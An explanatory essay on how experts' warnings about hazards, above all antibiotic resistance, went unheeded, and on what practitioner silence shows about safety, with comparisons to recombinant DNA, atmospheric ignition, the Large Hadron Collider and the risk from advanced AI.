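Governments can hear experts' warnings about a hazard and still do little about it. People who see the inaction may wrongly assume that no expert gave a warning.

Antibiotic resistance is a clear case of people failing to act on a risk that specialists had warned them about. Bacteria become resistant when they evolve ways of surviving a drug that used to kill them, and heavy use of the drug helps the resistant strains spread. The warnings began in the 1940s, and for most of the time since then, doctors and farmers kept increasing their use of antibiotics.

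### Warnings from the start

In December 1940, before penicillin was in medical use, the biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain reported that a common gut bacterium makes an enzyme that destroys the drug. *The Silent Pandemic* (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026) describes how they kept one penicillin solution at body temperature for three hours with an extract of the bacteria, and another without it. The solution with the extract completely lost its power to stop bacteria growing, while the other kept its full strength.

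According to *What's in a Name?*, a history of these drugs, researchers did not immediately see what this meant for patients, because they planned to use penicillin against other bacteria. But in 1942 Charles Rammelkamp and Thelma Maxon, working in Boston, found resistant staphylococci, one of penicillin's main targets, in hospital patients. They also produced resistance in the laboratory by exposing successive generations of the bacteria to weak doses.

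Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin in 1928, warned the public too. In June 1945 he told the New York Times that a "thoughtless person playing with penicillin" would be morally responsible if someone else died of a resistant infection, as *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* recounts. In his Nobel lecture that December, *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945), he advised, "If you use penicillin, use enough," and illustrated the point with the story of a Mr X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little. The surviving bacteria become resistant and infect his wife, who dies of pneumonia because the drug no longer works.

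Fleming's warning shows that a warning can identify a real hazard but be wrong about how it will come about. Jamrozik and Heriot (2022), in *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, explain that most resistance caused by treating people arises in bacteria other than those causing the infection, because the drug reaches them too. Longer courses seem to make this worse, so Fleming's advice to use plenty of the drug could add to the problem.

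Governments listened at first. In *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, a case study for AI Impacts, Harlan Stewart (2023) describes how the British government consulted Fleming and three other scientists in 1947 about controlling penicillin sales. The health minister told Parliament that the scientists were "unanimous that there would be very grave dangers to the public health" without controls, and Parliament passed the controls. By 1953 the United States also required a prescription, partly because of resistance. By then, manufacturers had put penicillin into lozenges, toothpaste and lipstick.

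Some doctors were less worried. One wrote in 1944 that resistance seemed less of a danger with penicillin than with older drugs, because penicillin was so difficult to administer that patients could hardly treat themselves with it. That reason no longer applied after 1951, when penicillin that people could swallow went on sale.

### Hospitals in the 1950s

The bacteriologist Mary Barber measured how fast resistance was spreading at Hammersmith Hospital in London. Orsini and colleagues report that the resistant share of staphylococcal strains from patients rose from 12.5% in April 1946 to 38% in June 1947, and to 59% in 1948. Barber wrote that year that indiscriminate use of penicillin was "seriously menacing its future reputation". Throughout the 1950s, resistant staphylococci caused outbreaks and deaths in hospitals around the world.

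Barber also found a partial remedy. She returned to Hammersmith in 1958 and tested ways of limiting resistance, and the policies she introduced there worked well. But Harlan Stewart thinks her research went largely unnoticed, and found no study from before 1957 of how common resistant strains were outside hospitals.

The British doctor Lindsay Batten warned colleagues in 1954 that they might "run clean out of effective ammunition". STAT (2016) wrote of Batten and other scientists of the time who warned of a coming crisis, "They were right, but they were ignored."

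### Farms and shared genes

In 1949 researchers at an American drug company found that small amounts of antibiotics made farm animals grow faster. The United States licensed antibiotics in feed in 1951. Two years later the British Parliament loosened its controls to allow them too, although one member asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". The members knew about resistance, but they also wanted cheaper food.

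At that time most experts thought that bacteria passed resistance only to their descendants. If that were so, doctors could hope to contain a resistant strain by stopping infections from spreading. By the early 1960s, Japanese researchers had shown that bacteria can also pass resistance genes directly to one another, even between species, on small pieces of DNA called plasmids. A single transfer can provide resistance to several drugs. A dangerous bacterium could therefore become resistant to drugs it had never encountered by picking up genes from a harmless one in a pig's gut.

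The microbiologist E. S. Anderson showed that such transfers were happening on British farms, and that a strain of *Salmonella* resistant to several drugs had caused severe food poisoning. Kirchhelle (2018) recounts in *Pharming animals* how Anderson's public warnings helped push the government to commission a review. The resulting Swann report recommended in November 1969 that farmers should need a vet's prescription for antibiotics important in human medicine. Britain put this into effect in 1971, and other Western European countries soon followed.

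The reform achieved much less than its supporters had hoped. Farm use of antibiotics in Britain dipped briefly and then rose, partly because vets prescribed higher doses. By the mid-1970s, the government's own studies showed that the partial ban had not reduced resistance. Officials kept silent to protect the policy, withholding the studies and continuing to recommend it abroad.

American regulators tried three times in the 1970s to restrict penicillin and tetracyclines in animal feed. Drug company lobbyists demanded concrete proof of harm, much as Robert Kehoe had done for lead, and in 1979 Congress in effect stopped the restrictions by calling for more research. Nonmedical use of antibiotics in the United States, mainly in feed, had grown from 110 tonnes in 1951 to 5,580 tonnes in 1978.

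Good evidence that resistance could spread from farms to people came from East Germany, which began feeding animals a new antibiotic, nourseothricin, in 1983. Microbiologists had not seen this type of resistance before. By 1990 they had found it in pigs, then in farm workers, then in the workers' families, and finally in people beyond the farms.

### How many people die

The most comprehensive estimate of deaths is *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in The Lancet in 2024. The researchers used 520 million records, including hospital discharges, laboratory tests and death certificates, to estimate five things for each country:

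1. how many deaths involved sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection
2. what share of those deaths came from each type of infection, such as pneumonia
3. which bacteria caused them
4. how often those bacteria resisted each drug
5. how much resistance increased the risk of dying

If every resistant infection had been treatable with the usual drugs, an estimated 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021. If those patients had not had an infection at all, an estimated 4.71 million fewer would have died, a figure that includes the 1.14 million.

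The researchers' central forecast is that these annual figures will rise to 1.91 million and 8.22 million in 2050. EconoTimes' *WHO Finds AMR Plans Lag as Study Projects 39.1 Million Deaths* (2026) reports the study's projected total of 39.1 million deaths from 2025 to 2050. An older, rougher forecast from a British review, of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, is better known, but other scientists have criticised it.

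All these figures depend heavily on modelling, because many countries collect little data. The first two steps of the Lancet estimate used detailed records from only 23 countries. The true toll may be higher in some places. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, where resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than models had suggested.

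Specialists were right that resistance would spread and kill people, but some also expected a collapse that has not come. In the mid-1960s, a medical journal warned that without drastic measures "very soon", doctors might be back in the "Middle Ages" of treating infections. Governments took no such measures, and more than half a century later antibiotics still cure most patients who need them. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five, though they rose by more than 80% among people over 70.

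### Why so little changed

Streptomycin, the tetracyclines and several other families of antibiotics reached doctors within about fifteen years of penicillin, so a hospital that could no longer rely on one drug could usually switch to another. Companies could use resistance to older drugs to sell newer ones. Harlan Stewart notes that research on resistance surged only in the late 1960s, when the discovery of new antibiotics began to slow. Until then, someone could accept everything Barber said about penicillin and still reasonably expect chemists to keep finding drugs that worked.

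The supply of new antibiotics later dwindled, in part because they earn too little. A patient takes an antibiotic for a week or two, but may take a blood pressure drug for life. Doctors also try to keep a new antibiotic in reserve to preserve its effectiveness, which reduces sales of the drugs medicine most needs. Many companies moved to more profitable work. Regulators have approved 13 new antibiotics against priority bacteria since 2017, but Orsini and colleagues report that some bacteria are already becoming less susceptible to recently introduced drugs.

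People who use antibiotics get the benefit, while the harm from resistance falls partly on others. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, as when each fishing crew gains by catching more fish until none are left. A doctor with a sick patient has a reason to prescribe antibiotics, and a farmer whose competitors use medicated feed has a reason to use it too.

Jamrozik and Heriot think this explanation is incomplete. Almost a third of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals do the patient no good, and people who have recently taken antibiotics are the most likely to get resistant infections. Much overuse therefore harms the user as well as everyone else. Doctors prescribe anyway partly because they fear being criticized for undertreating more than for overtreating, and another warning about resistance wouldn't remove that fear.

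Nobody was responsible for the whole problem. Doctors, vets, farmers, drug companies and regulators each controlled part of it, and resistant bacteria spread across borders, beyond the reach of any one country's rules. In 1959 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together leading specialists from several countries, but the meeting stalled over how to define resistance, and the WHO didn't take on a coordinating role for decades. American and West German regulators concentrated on antibiotic residues in food, while British regulators worried more about resistance.

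Responsibility is clearer on paper today. In a 2026 WHO survey, 173 of 183 countries had a national plan for dealing with resistance. But only 42 were funding, using and checking theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

### The Surgeon General's missing speech

Writers often illustrate the complacency of the 1960s with a remark attributed to William H. Stewart, the US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969, that it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases" and declare the war against them won. If Stewart had said this, someone well placed to know about the danger would have been denying it.

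In *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* (2013), Spellberg and Taylor-Blake searched newspapers, medical journals and congressional records and found no evidence that Stewart, a former US Surgeon General, said it was time to "close the book on infectious diseases." One bestselling book gives a 1967 speech as the source, but in that speech he said, "Warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field." In a 1968 speech at Johns Hopkins University, he argued that public health should turn more towards chronic illness, but added that "maintenance of a vigilant effort will always be required" against infections.

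The earliest printed versions of the remark they found were in May 1989 newspaper reports of a conference that he did not attend. One of the conference's organisers later said the source was a personal communication from someone who had not heard the speech either. The journalist who first printed the words as a quotation said they were spoken to Congress in 1969, but later said they were spoken at a meeting of health officers in 1967. *Control of Antimicrobial Resistance Requires an Ethical Approach*, a 2017 journal article, repeated a version of the story four years after it was corrected.

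Spellberg and Taylor-Blake cite other prominent doctors and scientists, including a Nobel laureate, who did believe between 1948 and the mid-1980s that medicine had largely overcome infectious disease. So the medical profession as a whole was confident while specialists in resistance were worried, and popular histories wrongly presented a cautious official as a spokesman for the confident view. Anyone who relies on often-repeated quotations to learn what experts think can make the same mistake.

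### Harlan Stewart's comparison with AI

Harlan Stewart compares early efforts against antibiotic resistance with efforts to reduce the risk from advanced AI. Both began long before the expected harm. Fleming warned of resistance at least 20 years before it became an urgent, widespread problem, if one dates that to the late 1960s. Both also required people to predict how a new technology would develop and how others would use it. But in Stewart's account, people working on resistance had more reliable feedback, and scientists were more concerned about resistance than about AI risk.

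The point about feedback is convincing, because a bacteriologist can breed resistant bacteria in a dish and count resistant infections on a ward, whereas nobody can study a superhuman AI before one exists. Feedback about policy was slower. The Swann report came 16 years after Parliament allowed antibiotics in animal feed. Stewart thinks that was still fast enough to prevent the worst outcome, because resistance builds up gradually. If AI caused a catastrophe suddenly, governments would not have 16 years to notice and correct a mistake.

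The evidence about scientific concern is weaker. Stewart contrasts the unanimous advice of 1947 with a 2022 survey in which 18% of machine-learning experts called AI alignment "not a real problem" or "not an important problem". But four advisers chosen by a government will agree more easily than hundreds of survey respondents, and Stewart found no comparable survey of scientists from the 1940s. Stewart also wrote in April 2023, a month before the CAIS statement on extinction. Agreement among scientists did not lead many of them to work on resistance. There was little research on it in the 1940s and even less in the 1950s.

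If Stewart is right on both points, resistance should have been the easier problem to act on. Scientists could demonstrate it in a laboratory, the government's advisers agreed about it, and their spokesman was one of the most famous scientists alive. Governments still did only part of what specialists wanted, and reversed some of it within a few years. Weak government action on AI is therefore poor evidence that AI researchers have not warned about its risks.

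### What an outsider would have noticed

The fourth premise of the argument from silence is that outsiders would have heard any warning. Some outsiders did hear warnings about antibiotic resistance. Fleming's was in the New York Times, and Look magazine wrote about "superbugs" in 1966. But the evidence that resistance was spreading, and most of the argument about what to do, appeared in medical journals and at professional meetings. Those reports did not meet Sanford Goldberg's condition, because they did not reach most of the people who might have relied on hearing them.

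People usually judge a hazard by what they can see others doing. By 1955, Barber had been publishing figures on resistance for years. But someone in Britain then would have seen doctors prescribing penicillin freely and farmers feeding it to pigs with Parliament's permission, and could naturally have concluded that the experts weren't worried.

Government inaction can be weak evidence that specialists are silent about a hazard. Suppose there is a 50% chance that specialists are warning about it, and that governments fail to act 90% of the time when specialists warn and 98% of the time when they don't. These numbers are invented, but they fit a world in which governments are slow to act on most things. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 to 0.98, so seeing no action would lower the chance that specialists are warning only from 50% to about 48%.

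Budgets and official attention can also mislead outsiders into thinking that an old danger has suddenly appeared. The Lancet study found that deaths from resistance rose only slightly between 1990 and 2019, but official alarm grew greatly in the last few of those years, after Britain's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, called resistance a "ticking time bomb" in 2013.

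## How often quiet fields turn out to be right

CFCs, leaded petrol and antibiotic resistance have detailed histories because they did harm. Few people write the history of a harmless refrigerant that engineers never worried about. Someone who trusts practitioner silence can fairly object that these cases were bound to make silence look unreliable, because people chose them knowing that they had ended in harm.

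The objection is sound. Sorting cases by whether the hazard was real and whether practitioners were quiet about it gives four groups.

| | Practitioners warned | Practitioners were quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard was real | Antibiotic resistance | CFCs before 1974 |
| The hazard was absent or minor | Recombinant DNA | Most things that anyone has ever made |

Silence is evidence of safety only if fields are more likely to be quiet about harmless things than about dangerous ones. Checking this requires knowing how often fields are quiet in each case. Histories of neglected hazards cover only the dangerous cases, so however many of them people collect, they won't learn how often fields are quiet about harmless things.

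Suppose inventors produce 1,000 new technologies, 50 of them dangerous. The table describes two imaginary worlds, one where practitioners take no notice of danger and one where they usually spot it.

| | Inattentive world | Attentive world |
|---|---|---|
| Fields quiet about a dangerous technology | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Fields quiet about a harmless technology | 760 of 950 | 940 of 950 |
| Share of quiet fields whose technology was harmless | 95% | 99% |

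In the inattentive world, fields are quiet 80% of the time whether or not there is any danger, so their silence isn't evidence either way. Quiet fields are still right 95% of the time, because 95% of the technologies are harmless. A good record therefore doesn't show that silence is evidence of safety. A list of disasters in quiet fields also proves little, since a historian could find ten of them in either world.

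### The cases nobody records

Practitioners are silent about an enormous number of hazards that turn out not to be real, though the number depends on how one counts. A hazard is a technology paired with a possible harm, such as zips with deafness or ballpoint ink with bee deaths. Anyone could make quiet fields look almost infallible by adding more pairs like these. A fair count would include only harms that somebody could reasonably have suspected at the time, which is a matter of judgment.

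These cases also leave few records, because researchers have little reason to study a danger that nobody suspects and journals have little reason to publish the result. Even research on suspected hazards tends to focus on familiar ones. The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* criticizes traditional science for requiring repetition to verify findings, and calls for more work on poorly known risks.

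Some technologies that we count as harmless, and whose practitioners have raised no alarm, presumably cause harm we haven't recognized yet. Anyone sorting technologies in 1970 would have put CFCs in this group.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The two volumes of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013, contain cases chosen largely by outcome. The first covers 14 hazards that its preface describes as well known, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. In each, somebody gave an early warning and governments failed to act, so the volume is mainly about neglected warnings and only partly about silence. The second is more varied and, according to PreventionWeb, includes five stories that show the benefits of responding quickly.

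The editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* mentions the Y2K computer bug as a candidate for later study. Such cases are hard to classify. Programmers spent years correcting dates before January 2000, so the lack of disasters could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the repairs worked.

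For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. They accepted a case as a regulatory false positive only if it met two criteria:

1. Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it.
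2. Later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67–95% on a scale used by climate scientists), that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
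| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false positives were food irradiation, an American crop disease called southern corn leaf blight, and the 1976 swine flu campaign. In that campaign, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population after soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new flu strain resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19. Flu specialists supported the plan because three theories about the timing of epidemics all pointed to an outbreak. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came.

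Four false alarms out of 88 cases is a strikingly low count, but it depends heavily on Hansen and Tickner's criteria. They exclude the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism because no regulator acted on it. That claim was still a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since a series of large studies found no link and fewer British parents had their children vaccinated while the scare lasted. Hansen and Tickner also require strong evidence before calling something harmless, which leaves more than a third of the cases undecided.

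Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier version of the review for calling highly uncertain risks "real". For example, it counted the lack of a known safe exposure level as a reason to call a risk real, and treated disputed statistical associations as causes. Cox pointed out that even a nonexistent risk could meet such standards. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but remain confident that there are few genuine false positives.

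Another study found a much higher share of false alarms. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University judged 31 health warnings that had caused public controversy between 1948 and 1971, with a generation of hindsight. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 were valid and 13, or 42%, were false. Fewer than 5% of Hansen and Tickner's cases were false, even though theirs was a list of *alleged* false alarms. Both studies cover the scare over weedkiller on American cranberries, which the review calls false, while Hansen and Tickner consider the evidence unsettled.

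Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or citizens' groups. The amount of news coverage did not help distinguish them. But Rachel Carson, who wrote about the harm DDT did to wildlife, was not a research scientist at such an institution, so people who judged warnings by their source would have put too little trust in one of the most important warnings of the period.

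Neither study measures how strong silence is as evidence, because every case in both began with a warning and so belongs in the left-hand column of the first table. The cases help show how far people should trust an alarm, but not how often fields are quiet when nothing is wrong. They also don't support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, because nobody counted both in the same sample.

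### Biologists who stopped their own experiments

The history of recombinant DNA complicates both sides of the argument about AI. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments. They feared creating infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance", as quoted in *Trust in Science*.

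*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) describes the worry that a harmless microbe might become dangerous if it acquired genes for resisting antibiotics, making a toxin or causing cancer. Many scientists disliked the proposed halt to the research, but everyone observed it. In February 1975 researchers met with lawyers, journalists and officials at Asilomar in California, and decided that the work should resume under strict rules. They had little data, and some well-known participants objected.

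After twenty years and millions of experiments, Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from the technology. They concluded that the scientists who had seen no risk had been right. Genes also turned out to move between species in nature, which undercut the fear that laboratories were breaching a natural barrier. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, likewise judge that the fears of dangerous new microbes were "greatly overstated".

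Early containment rules could have prevented some accidents, so the lack of harm in the first few years is weak evidence that there was no danger. The lack of harm in later years is much stronger evidence, because regulators relaxed the rules as knowledge grew. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching some of them.

The episode supports the premise that practitioners who recognise a danger will speak. These biologists warned about a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone and interrupted their own promising work to do so, which is evidence against the view that scientists never speak against their own interests. But the episode is also a reason to be cautious about warnings from AI researchers, since informed and sincere practitioners turned out to be wrong about a technology whose dangers they could only imagine. Hansen and Tickner's list omits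 the episode, which suggests that their search missed at least one famous candidate.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Physicists twice examined a possible global catastrophe and published their reasons for dismissing it. The first case began in 1942, when Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the heat of a bomb made enough of them fuse, that energy might make nearby nuclei fuse too, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

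Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, calculated that a nuclear bomb was incredibly unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. In an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Emil Konopinski and others then studied the question in much more detail. The answer depends on whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. Hot electrons radiate energy, and air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes instead of keeping the reaction going. A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, found that such losses "always overcompensate the gains", even under assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger. The scientists still wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental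 basis.

Before the first bomb test in July 1945, the public didn't know that physicists had considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicists were silent because the project was secret, so outsiders could have learned nothing about the risk from their silence, even though the atmosphere was safe.

In March 1946, after much public discussion of whether a bomb could ignite the surrounding air or water, Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why it could not. A bomb contains a lot of inert material, so it heats the air or water around it to only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is about 20 million degrees, and even there the carbon would take millions of years to burn. That is at least 10<sup>14</sup> times too slow for an explosion. A star can keep burning because its heat escapes very slowly, whereas a small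 volume of hot water would quickly lose its heat to the water around it.

Bethe also discussed how the argument could fail. The calculation applied well-tested theory to energies below those normally used in laboratories, which is safer than applying it to higher ones. A resonance, which makes nuclei react unusually readily at a particular energy, might have made the result wrong, so he allowed for the strongest one possible. He admitted that the comparison with stars relied partly on theory about their interiors, and he insisted that scientists repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb.

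Unlike outsiders during the war, Bethe's readers knew that someone had examined this specific danger. They also knew what would have to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, and other physicists could check each step.

Weapons scientists made large errors in other calculations. *Experiment in annihilation* cites a newspaper report that the American hydrogen bomb tested in March 1954 was expected to yield four to six megatons but produced about fourteen. An error of that size would be disastrous with a safety margin of a factor of two, but it hardly matters with a margin of 10<sup>14</sup>.

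Retelling can also distort a denial. Arthur Compton, who had overseen some of the early work, discussed the danger with the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of catastrophe at slightly less than one in three million. Other versions give three in a million. Bethe later said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all.

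### The collider reviews and their critics

The second case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a strange form of matter that would convert everything it touched. CERN, the laboratory that built the machine, published safety reviews in 2003 and 2008, before the first collisions.

The reviewers' main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, many of them with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth is still here. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Physicists answered by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If such black holes were dangerous,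 these stars would not have survived as long as they have.

Most of the 2008 reviewers worked at CERN, which had an interest in running the machine. But their argument was public, so physicists elsewhere could check it for mistakes.

A deeper criticism came from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in 2010. They pointed out that when an argument makes a catastrophe look extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument itself is wrong may be the larger risk:

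chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. The chance of a flaw therefore limits how much reassurance a single argument can give, however good it is. Several independent arguments would give more, because all of them would have to fail. These numbers are illustrative, and they don't show that the collider was dangerous.

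The collider has since run for years without destroying anything, but we can learn less from this than it seems, because nobody would be left to record the failure if it had caused human extinction. Any surviving record of extinction risks will show that humanity survived them, whether practitioners were perceptive or lucky.

### Experts' worries and the public's

One way to test whether experts worry less about safer technologies is to compare their risk ratings for many of them. In a 1979 study, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power first, while 15 specialists in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The League members ranked X-rays 22nd, while the specialists ranked them seventh. The specialists' ratings closely followed estimates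 of how many people each activity killed in a year, and the public's followed them less closely.

This is encouraging evidence that experts' worry can track danger, but the experts were risk assessors, not people who build reactors or X-ray machines. They also had death figures to guide them. The study can't show how well either group would judge a hazard that has not yet caused any casualties.

### What a proper test would need

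*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) shows how much difference an unbiased sample can make. Earlier researchers had compared a few prominent cases and disagreed about whether Europe or the United States was more cautious. Hammitt and colleagues gathered nearly 12,000 entries from 403 published lists of risks, reduced them to 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. Averaged over those 100, the two did not differ significantly in caution between 1970 and 2004.

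Their list wouldn't work for studying silence, because a risk could appear on it only if someone had already discussed it. CFCs and ozone would have been missing from any such list in 1965. A test of silence has to start from technologies instead:

1. Draw technologies at random from a list made before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as the patents granted in 1950.
2. Pick a date for each, perhaps 15 years after it went on sale. Have one team search the trade journals and conference proceedings up to that date for warnings, reasoned denials and signs that anyone had studied the possible harms.
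3. Have a second team, which has not seen the first team's results, judge from present evidence whether the technology did serious harm.
4. Compare how often practitioners were quiet about the dangerous technologies and about the harmless ones.

If only 5% of technologies are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will contain about five dangerous ones, which is too few to learn from. Researchers could instead take 100 dangerous technologies and 100 harmless ones. This sample wouldn't show how common danger is, but it would show how often practitioners were quiet about each kind. If they had been quiet about 60 of the dangerous technologies and 90 of the harmless ones, silence would multiply the odds of danger by two-thirds, lowering a 10% probability to 6.9%. The dangerous technologies would have to come from as complete a list as possible, because taking them from books about ignored warnings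 would bring back the original bias.

Such a study would still have problems. Coders judging a case like asbestos will already know that it proved harmful. They will count undiscovered dangers as harmless, which makes silence look more reliable than it is, and they may mistake a hazard averted because of a warning for a false alarm. Harm is also a matter of degree. As the National Academies say of decisions about whether a substance causes cancer, actual problems are "generally not so black or white". No study of this kind seems to exist, so nobody knows the real rates.

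### AI has no finished case

Even a well-measured average would be an uncertain guide to AI. The second team could judge a refrigerant or a sweetener because people had used it for decades. We can't yet place AI in either row of the table, because the feared harm would come mainly from systems more capable than today's.

The physicists had advantages that AI researchers lack. They could use a well-tested theory to calculate how air behaves when heated, and stars and cosmic rays had provided natural experiments lasting billions of years. There is no comparable record of machines more capable than people. The best arguments for calm about AI depend on forecasts about robots, supply chains and what governments would do, which are much harder to check than the physics of nitrogen.

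Recombinant DNA is a closer parallel to AI, because practitioners worried about organisms that did not yet exist. But they could learn more by starting with the safest experiments behind strict containment and relaxing the rules as results came in. AI developers can do some of this by testing each model before building a stronger one, but a good result is reassuring about the next model only if that model behaves like the one tested.
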